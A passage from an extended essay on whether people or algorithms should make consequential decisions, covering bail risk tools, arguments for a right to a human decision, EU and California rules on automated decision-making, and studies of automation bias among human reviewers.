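They don't think codes of ethics for AI will prevent this, because people must turn values into something a machine can process before building them in. In their view, people who believe they control such systems are already adapting to them. They recommend keeping AI to reckoning tasks and teaching more judgement in business schools.

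The second premise describes a risk score much better than a language model, because a language model can suggest that a county is pursuing the wrong goal. The third is plausible, and it doesn't depend on what machines can do. One of the paper's examples is the fitness tracker. Someone who starts using one to count her steps may come to think of health as whatever the tracker counts. Her idea of health has changed, but she is no worse at walking or at noticing that she feels ill. A change in values is different from a loss of skill, and the argument needs evidence of both.

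Moser and colleagues illustrate loss of skill with examples but do not measure it. They mention drivers who followed an outdated navigation system into the harbour at Marseille. Those drivers were presumably still able to recognise a harbour, so the accidents are better evidence of inattention than of lost skill.

Better evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. Before then, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors practise in one setting, whereas people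 make moral judgements all day, mostly without consulting anything.

The evidence about moral judgement is therefore mostly indirect. Experiments show that advice can change a person's verdict, but not that she later judges worse without it. Hills's account gives some reason to expect a loss, since abilities gained through practice may fade when people stop practising. It also suggests that the effect depends on how people use the model. Someone who argues with it about oysters is practising the abilities on Hills's list, unlike someone who just collects verdicts. A study could compare these two groups after several months by asking them to explain their views on new cases without help.

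A loss of this kind would be harder to notice than most. If McGrath is right, moral judgement is the only way to check moral advice, so someone who has stopped making moral judgements may never find out that her adviser was wrong. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map, by contrast, still learns of her navigation system's mistake when she arrives in the wrong town.

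## Reasons for wanting a person to decide

Evidence going back nearly a century indicates that people are no better than machines at the predictive part of a judge's job. Yet people who want a human judge often assume that she will get more cases right. Given the evidence, anyone who still wants a person to decide needs either an unusually good person or a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy.

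### People against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the count in predicting who would succeed on parole, but much less accurate in predicting who would fail, and that they left many cases undecided.

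Paul Meehl found about 20 such comparisons for his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and in every one the formula was at least as accurate as the people. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues gathered 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted a difference only if it was about as large as getting 60% right instead of 50%. The formula was more accurate by that standard in 64 studies and people were in 8, while the other 64 showed no difference large enough to count.

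In most of these studies, the people had all the information the formula used, and more. Their experience made little difference to how well they predicted. The eight studies in which people predicted better had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field in which people are likely to do better. The studies that found no clear difference show that people often predict about as well as a formula, though usually at greater cost.

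Algorithms' advantage over people can also be small. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica criticised. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Bail judges rarely get such prompt feedback, and they never find out what the people they jailed would have done.

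### The defendants nobody can check

Researchers have the same problem. They can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. This selective labels problem makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would have done better than the judges whose decisions produced the data.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants partly by using differences between judges. Suppose the court calendar sends similar defendants to two judges. The lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80 out of 100, and 15 of them miss court. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80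 did. That is four fewer than among the 80 the strict judge released, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls this a heuristic "contraction" method.

Using records from New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in a 2018 paper that an algorithm could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Missed appearances, which the paper's main analysis calls "crime", are the risk that New York law told judges to consider. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would also have fallen. The American Conservative's report on the study noted that judges had released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%.

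These headline figures are less certain than the comparison between two judges. Contraction can't show how defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, so an estimate for a whole city has to assume that they resemble released defendants with similar records. That assumption may be wrong, because if a judge jailed a man after hearing him threaten a witness, his file may look just like a harmless man's. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that when judges know more than the file contains, the data may give only a range of possible answers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that, under cash bail, whether a defendant goes home, and so whether anyone learns how he would have behaved, may depend on whether he can pay.

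Judges who see a risk score can still predict less accurately than the algorithm that produced it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who had such a score and often overrode it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who simply disliked jailing people wouldn't look like a bad predictor. Across all the judges, overriding raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done no worse by overriding at random.

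The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing about another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. A county that could identify its best judges would have a good reason to let them override the score. It couldn't identify them by length of experience, which was similar in both groups, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

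A judge who predicts badly may still weigh the harms of jail against those of crime more sensibly than the county's matrix does, but she can't do so without a rough idea of the risks.

### Federal judges and GPT-4o on one appeal

Comparisons with language models usually give the models a different task, deciding a legal question. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the papers portrayed him sympathetically. Of the two, only the precedent should have affected the judges' decisions. But the portrayal had a large effect, and the precedent had no detectable effect.

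Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the portrait, as law students had done. Posner and Saran couldn't get it to behave more like the judges by changing its instructions.

If a judge's job is to apply the law, GPT-4o did it better here. But this comparison involved one case and a model from 2024, and Shaw and colleagues found in an experiment that irrelevant emotional material changed other models' moral verdicts. The judges may also have been right to care about more than the precedent. Nobody can settle that by counting correct answers, because people disagree about which answers are correct.

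### Answerability

People who care about answerability think that when the state jails a man, it owes him reasons from somebody who can defend them against his objections and take the consequences if the reasons are bad. A points table can't do any of this, so they think it shouldn't decide whether he goes to jail.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the state generally owes people reasons. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania discusses Huq's article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) in *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review. Huq points out that police stops in the street and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals typically come without an explicit justification. This is a fair point about governments in general, but a refusal to hear an appeal leaves in place a decision that the lower court has usually explained,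 while the man in jail may have only the bail decision.

In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention it. If human judges' reasons often leave out what influenced them, a defendant who gets a human decision may still not learn why he is in jail.

But written reasons are useful even when they aren't the real ones. If a judge writes that she is detaining the nineteen-year-old because he missed a hearing, his lawyer can prove he was in hospital, and a higher court can overrule her. The next defendant can ask why she treated him differently. People could use a language model's reasons in the same way, provided an official adopts them as her own and has to defend them.

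So answerability doesn't require a person at the moment of decision, but it does require someone who can look at this man's case afterward and change the result. Officials who can defend the matrix in general are not enough, because they have never heard of his hospital stay. The review also has to happen soon, since an answer after three weeks in jail may come too late to save his job.

### Reciprocity

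Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expected arguments based on accuracy to weaken as machines improved, so they looked for one that would still hold. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to being judged in turn. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which makes her verdict part of how citizens govern themselves rather than something imposed from outside. Nobody can put a machine on trial, so they conclude that it shouldn't judge people.

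However, the roles of judge and defendant are often reversible only in theory. A bail judge is very unlikely to spend a night in jail after a fight outside a shop. An adult who sentences a fifteen-year-old in a juvenile court can never be tried there herself, yet few people think this makes the court illegitimate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the judge was fifteen once, and that the roles only have to be reversible in some meaningful sense. But if the requirement is that loose, the officials who wrote the county's matrix can meet it too, because the matrix applies to them and their children. Perhaps reversibility matters because a judge who could be in the dock will imagine herself there and decide more carefully. That is an empirical claim about how people decide, and the bail studies give little reason for confidence in it.

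Reciprocity is most convincing for juries, which courts pick more or less at random from the people who have to live under the law. A jury is meant to have ordinary citizens decide, so reciprocity requires people at the moment of decision. It gives less support to a professional judge who has forty cases to hear in a morning.

### Discretion and mercy

Defenders of discretion think the final decision should belong to a person who can notice what the matrix leaves out, such as the frightened neighbour or the disabled mother.

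Judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had the final say, and most of them made outcomes worse by using it. Discretion can also be unfair. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to the disparate impact of release decisions, meaning that it remained when comparing defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Algorithms can produce such differences too, but a county can at least test an algorithm on thousands of cases before using it.

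This is a good reason to limit judges' discretion, but it doesn't justify eliminating it, since the best 10% of judges used theirs well. A county might let judges override the score only for reasons that the score leaves out, and then check whether those overrides were right.

Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow even though the rules fit his case. It has little place in bail decisions, because a person awaiting trial doesn't yet deserve any punishment that a judge could spare him. It matters more in sentencing and pardons. The argument for leaving mercy to people is that only someone entitled to punish can choose not to. A program that shortens the sentence whenever a file mentions a sick child is applying another rule rather than choosing to be merciful.

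A drawback of mercy is that the next defendant may get a less merciful judge. Before the American Civil War, some Northern juries refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi used the same freedom to acquit the men who had murdered Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. A legal system that lets people ignore the rules out of mercy can't easily stop them from doing so out of prejudice.

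Even so, a country that values mercy can let a system propose sentences, as long as people who know the individual case have the power to step in afterwards and reduce them, as a governor does with a pardon.

### Democratic authority

The presiding judge has an authority that the retired judge in the gallery lacks, because the public gave it to her through its laws and elections and can overrule her. This may mean that a machine can't have such authority, since it is not a citizen and holds no office.

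But legislatures can authorise procedures as well as people. Many already let cameras and computers issue speeding fines, and a county that adopts a matrix is doing something similar. Having a human review a decision does not in itself make it more democratic. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* objects that the outcome would then depend on which reviewer a person got, and argues that citizens should settle what counts as right.

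Democratic authority therefore depends mainly on the people who set the rules. It is easier to establish for a points table than for a language model. Councillors can read the table, argue about whether being under 21 should add a point, and vote to change it. They can't do this with a network of billions of numbers, and the company that trained it may replace it with a version that nobody on the council has discussed. If a county did use a language model in court, its authority to do so would look much stronger if it had tested a fixed version in public and kept the power to withdraw it.

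### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias described another worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. If it then harms someone, it seems unfair to blame any of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

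1. It is permissible to kill people in war only if someone can fairly be held responsible for their deaths.
2. If a weapon chooses its own targets in ways nobody can predict, it is unfair to hold its programmer or the commanding officer responsible.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either, because nothing would count as punishing it.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

The second premise is doubtful. A commander who sends a weapon he knows is unpredictable into a town risks other people's lives, and we can blame him for that even if he didn't foresee each death. Similarly, a county might adopt a tool knowing that one in ten of the defendants it releases will be arrested again. The county can't say which ones, but we can ask why it thought the risk was worth taking. Sparrow's argument is stronger where people took every reasonable precaution and the system still did something nobody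 could have expected. Even then, the law can make someone pay compensation, although the victim's family may also want somebody to blame.

Human judges leave a gap of this sort too. If a judge in the United States wrongly jails a man, he may blame her, but he generally can't sue her for damages, because the law protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial decisions.

Putting a person in charge at the last moment can make things worse if she can't really influence the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements with a human reviewer often fail for reasons outside her control, and that the law should avoid making her a scapegoat. Where the gap in responsibility can be closed, closing it takes someone who agreed beforehand to answer for the system and had the power to refuse to use it.

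### Better decisions instead of human ones

Huq considers most of these reasons and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision. When an algorithm is flawed, he wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". He accepts that some decisions, such as fundamental choices about values, may not suit machines. But he thinks algorithmic bias is often easier to correct than human bias, and that a right to human decisions could block improvements.

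Coglianese agrees and proposes asking whether any automated system is better than the people it would replace. He thinks the public may eventually demand a right to machine decisions in some cases. One of his examples is eBay's automated dispute tool, whose users are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence for automating courts, because people who have disputes may be those who trade most and, unlike defendants, they can go elsewhere if they dislike the result.

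In *Automation Rights*, Orly Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on a human when the stakes are highest, even in fields such as health care and transport where she thinks automation has proved effective. This is less puzzling than she suggests, because people most want someone to answer for the result when the stakes are high. But if an automated system would save more lives, insisting on a human may lead to avoidable deaths.

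Asking which decision is better works well when people agree on the aim. Huq includes due process, privacy and equality in what makes a machine decision good. A county that adopts his proposal still has to decide how many extra missed hearings to accept in order to give every defendant a chance to speak, and it cannot work that out by testing the system.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) reaches a similar verdict about the right but proposes a different remedy. He examines several proposed purposes for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* quotes him saying that a human in the loop often "won't work", because she doesn't necessarily protect people from bias or error. He wants the law to foster human agency before, after and above the loop, instead of granting a general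 right to have a person in it. In the bail case, this might mean giving defence lawyers a say in which tool the county buys, letting defendants challenge their results, and appointing a body that can suspend the tool.

*The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three rights that people often confuse: to challenge a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Answerability supports only the right to challenge a decision. Reciprocity would support keeping machines off juries. Whether a person should be involved in every serious decision depends mostly on whether the argument from dignity succeeds.

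### Dignity and the moral weight of a decision

Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She argues that something is lost when judges or doctors hand such decisions to AI, even if it always reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Judges and doctors have special duties to the people in front of them, including a duty to show them recognition respect, the respect that everyone is owed simply as a person.
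2. When a decision could change someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight, which means endorsing it for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to him.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and isn't vulnerable as people are.
4. An official who merely reports the system's output doesn't do it either.
5. So handing over the decision denies the person respect, even when the decision is right.

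This differs from a responsibility gap, which matters when something goes wrong and nobody can fairly be blamed. On Susienka's view, the nineteen-year-old has a complaint even if jailing him was correct and the county accepts full responsibility.

She also objects that a system judges people by statistics: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me." Her claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability goes too far. A doctor who says that nine out of ten patients recover has told her patient something useful, and a judge who meets a defendant in person also relies on what she has learned from other people. The objection does work against a table that can't take account of the hospital stay, but it is weaker against a language model that has read the whole file.

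Huq gives the best reply to the main argument. A human hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes through a person's failings in public, perhaps in a few minutes, and may dislike them. Huq thinks an impersonal decision might protect the person's dignity better. Susienka partly accepts this, and would let people have an AI judge if they want one, for example because the courts have treated them unfairly before. But if defendants can waive their right to a human decision, her argument supports a right to choose more directly than a ban on machines.

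She doesn't think it is enough for a person to approve what a system recommends. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for systems they only partly control. So Susienka and Adams-Prassl agree that a nominal human decision doesn't protect anyone's dignity, but they differ over the remedy, since she wants a person who really decides. Of the reasons considered here, hers most clearly requires a human when the decision is made, though a judge who rushes through cases without thinking about the people in them wouldn't satisfy it.

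Susienka's other argument, which follows John Dewey, is that citizens flourish only if they take responsibility for their society, and that handing over decisions will weaken both their habit of doing so and their ability. Judges who apply a law to actual people have to keep asking whether it is right. Ziyaad Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, likewise argues that automating moral and political decisions reduces people's capacity to make them. Both arguments are plausible, but only a few officials decide bail cases, and automating their work wouldn't stop anyone else from arguing about who should be in jail. The argument is stronger against automating juries or votes. It would also be hard to justify having a judge decide to the person jailed by saying that making the decision was good for the judge.

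Susienka allows that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so we have to decide how much accuracy to give up for the sake of respect. Suppose a county jails 1,000 people before trial, and using an algorithm would let it safely release 420 of them, in line with Kleinberg and colleagues' most optimistic estimate. It would be perverse to keep those 420 in jail so that a person could show them respect, when most of them would surely prefer to go home.

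The county might not have to choose, because it could release everyone the algorithm recommends releasing and bring only the others before a judge, who could release more of them. Nobody would then stay in jail unless a person had looked at his case and decided that he should. Decisions would be less accurate, though, if judges released the wrong people. The proposal also leaves out the victim, whom Susienka mentions only briefly. A woman who lives next door to the man who attacked her might feel that she, too, was owed a person's attention before the county released him on the algorithm's recommendation.

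## When a decision counts as made by a person

Most reasons for wanting a person to decide assume that we can tell when a person has decided. If a judge reads the file, thinks about it and signs an order that a computer drafted, the decision seems to be hers, but if she signs forty such orders in ten minutes, it seems to be the computer's. European and California law now attach consequences to this difference, though neither defines it precisely.

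### Five ways to involve a person

| Arrangement | How it would work in a bail court |
|---|---|
| The person decides with advice | The judge looks at the score and makes up her own mind |
| The person approves each output | The system drafts an order, which takes effect only if the judge signs it |
| The person can step in | The system's order takes effect unless the judge stops it |
| The person reviews on appeal | The system decides, and a judge hears only the cases that defendants contest |
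| The person only sets the rules | Officials choose the system and its thresholds, and nobody looks at individual cases |

Human oversight usually means one of the first four. In the first two, no order takes effect until the judge acts. In the other two, the system's output stands unless somebody objects. This matters because busy judges may not check it and many defendants don't know how to appeal.

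An organisation can also use different arrangements for different outcomes. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A person therefore makes the decisions in which a mistake would deprive someone of aid. This works only if staff reach the end of the queue before the aid runs out. Otherwise, the system has in effect rejected the people it put last.

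### What makes a decision her own

Having the last word isn't enough to make a decision the judge's own. She also needs:

- authority to depart from the output;
- the information that bears on the case, including what the system left out;
- time to consider it; and
- the competence to assess the case and to know how the system tends to go wrong.

Finally, she has to depart from the output when the case warrants it. European data protection authorities adopted a similar standard in their 2018 guidelines, which require that the review be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

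A person can have formal authority over a decision but little real control over it. If a judge can agree with a score in one click but has to write a page and get a supervisor's approval to disagree, she will often agree. A judge who sees only a name and a score can't find out that the nineteen-year-old was in hospital, even if she is free to overrule the score.

The requirement to depart from the system when warranted is the hardest to check. A judge who agrees with the system 98% of the time may be reading every file carefully and finding the system nearly always right, or she may not be reading the files at all. A court could find out by giving her practice files with known mistakes and seeing whether she notices them. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. The decision is hers if she would have decided differently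 had the relevant facts been different, even if she never overrules the system.

These conditions don't make a decision good. A judge could meet all but the last, often overrule the system, and still be wrong nearly every time.

### 72 seconds for each case

Suppose a benefits agency asks one official to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. At 250 words a minute, she can read 300 words in that time, or about a page, so if the files run to ten pages, she can't read them in full.

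She could divide her time less evenly. If she spends 20 seconds on each of 380 cases that look routine, she has nearly 18 minutes for each of the other 20. That may be sensible, but she has really decided only 20 cases. In the other 380 she only has the chance to step in, whatever the agency's forms say about approval. How well this works depends on who picks the 20. If the system picks the cases it is least certain about, she will rarely see the mistakes it makes with confidence.

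Real reviewers have had far less than 72 seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up routine payments, but nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand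 human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, however much the system influenced her. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts this with Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection. The convention lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them, even if the decision wasn't fully automated.

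A company might therefore try to escape Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a German bank had refused somebody a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision, if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low enough.

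The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank how the score came about, and the bank didn't know. SCHUFA knew, but wouldn't have had to explain it, because the decision would have been the bank's.

The Court rightly considered what people do with a score rather than their job titles. But it gave no test for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement can't serve as one, for the same reason that applied to the judge. A better test would be whether the bank's staff had information that SCHUFA lacked and sometimes refused or approved a loan because of it.

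### What the person is owed as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different might. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

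Some critics doubt that such explanations are possible for complex models. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, points out that the usual methods only approximate what a complex model did, so they can't reliably reveal an unfair decision. He would allow fully automated decisions only with models simple enough to follow, and would not automate decisions such as bail, which depend on what a person will choose to do.

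The Court's suggestion partly avoids the problem. The company can find out whether the woman would have got her contract with a higher income by changing that figure and running the model again. The answer is exact, even if nobody knows how the model reached it. But the company has to choose which changes to try, and it can't vary a fact the model never received. An explanation of the nineteen-year-old's score could show how much the missed hearing counted against him, but not what would have happened if the tool's data had included the hospital.

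### The attempt to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The Court had read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The digital rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, seemed to agree at first, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change.

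The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), seems to take a middle course. Its introductory notes again describe a right not to be subject to such decisions, but they also say that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. A human could make nearly any decision about a loan or a phone contract, so an exception limited to decisions that no human could make would cover almost nothing.

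The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 remains law until the talks finish.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

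The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to decide who gets essential benefits, and those that help courts apply the law to a case.

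Together these articles cover most of the conditions for a decision to be a person's own. But they don't specify how much time an overseer needs or require anyone to check that she catches mistakes. An agency could train the official who has 400 cases to review, give her full authority to overrule the system, and still leave her only 72 seconds for each case.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an amending law in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Article 86 is also delayed. It will entitle people to an explanation of a listed system's role in a decision that significantly affected them, even if a human made the final decision.

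### California's law against firing by algorithm

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers who use automated systems to discipline or fire employees. Sen. McNerney's office, which speaks for the bill's author, described it as the first such law in the United States. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies on one primarily, it must:

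- have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews;
- ignore the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading; and
- tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system, that a person reviewed the result, and whom to contact.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags a worker as chronically absent. If her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag against her.

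Under the law, an output does not stand if the reviewer is unsure, because she has to find something that supports it. In most arrangements, it stands unless she finds something wrong with it. The law is an improvement, but the reviewer may corroborate the output from the same data that produced it. If the timecards are wrong, both the system and the reviewer may conclude that the worker was absent.

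An employer also has an incentive to claim that it used the system as only one consideration among many. So once somebody shows that the employer used a system, the law requires the employer to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, which may not worry a large company.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, where an applicant may never learn that a system screened her out.

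### How other countries frame the right

*The right to human decision* finds that the EU, the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Uruguay and others have endorsed some version of the right. Many of the endorsements are ethical guidelines that nobody can enforce in court.

Rules on automated decisions differ in the role they give people. China's data protection law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation and reject a decision made only by automated means. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that some American states have similar rights in consumer law. China's highest court went further in 2022, declaring that AI must not decide cases in place of judges. Canada's rules for federal agencies require a human to make the final decision where the effects could be serious. Brazil's law gives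 people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but its president vetoed a clause requiring a person to do the reviewing, so the review may also be automated.

Each of these rights requires a way to tell human decisions from automated ones, and *The right to human decision* expects that distinction to blur further as people and machines work together. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as human just by having someone sign it, but regulators and courts still have to work out what counts as meaningful.

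### Whether overseers notice mistakes

All these laws assume that a person who can correct a system will do so when it is wrong. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often won't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite available evidence that it is wrong, or to miss things it doesn't report.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid didn't flag a problem, the students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

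Experts follow wrong advice from AI too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The difference overstates the effect of the advice if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to classify. A randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) avoids this problem by giving all the doctors the same cases. All 44 had been trained to use AI and had help from a language model, but the researchers put errors into some of the advice given to half of them. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

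Biased advice has a similar effect. In a 2025 study by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job applicants. With no AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed the recommendations in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers who wouldn't have to work with whoever they picked, so real managers might take more care.

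However, people may not defer to computers more than to human experts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave people, including Dutch civil servants, the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found that they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. If so, some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary reliance on advice, and replacing the system with a human adviser wouldn't fix it.

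Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some banned decisions made solely by algorithms, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human involvement. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. Worse, the policies make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because the agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch the system's mistakes.

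Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, with evidence from experiments. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. This would be slow for minor tools, but the agency should bear the burden of proof, because if it relies on a reviewer to catch errors, it ought to know how many she catches.

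### When people improve on a system

Reviewers can also introduce errors of their own. Suppose a share *e* of a system's yes-or-no outputs are wrong, and a reviewer reverses a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. She makes the results more accurate only if

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

If the system gets 10% of 400 cases wrong, it produces 40 wrong outputs and 360 right ones. A reviewer who reverses 5% of the right ones spoils 18 cases, so she has to correct more than 18 of the 40 mistakes to reduce the total number of errors. Now suppose the developers cut the error rate to 2% and she reviews just as well as before. Only eight mistakes remain, but she will spoil about 20 right outputs, so she adds more errors than she removes even if she corrects all eight.

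Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the system, but adding a person made the results worse when the system was better.

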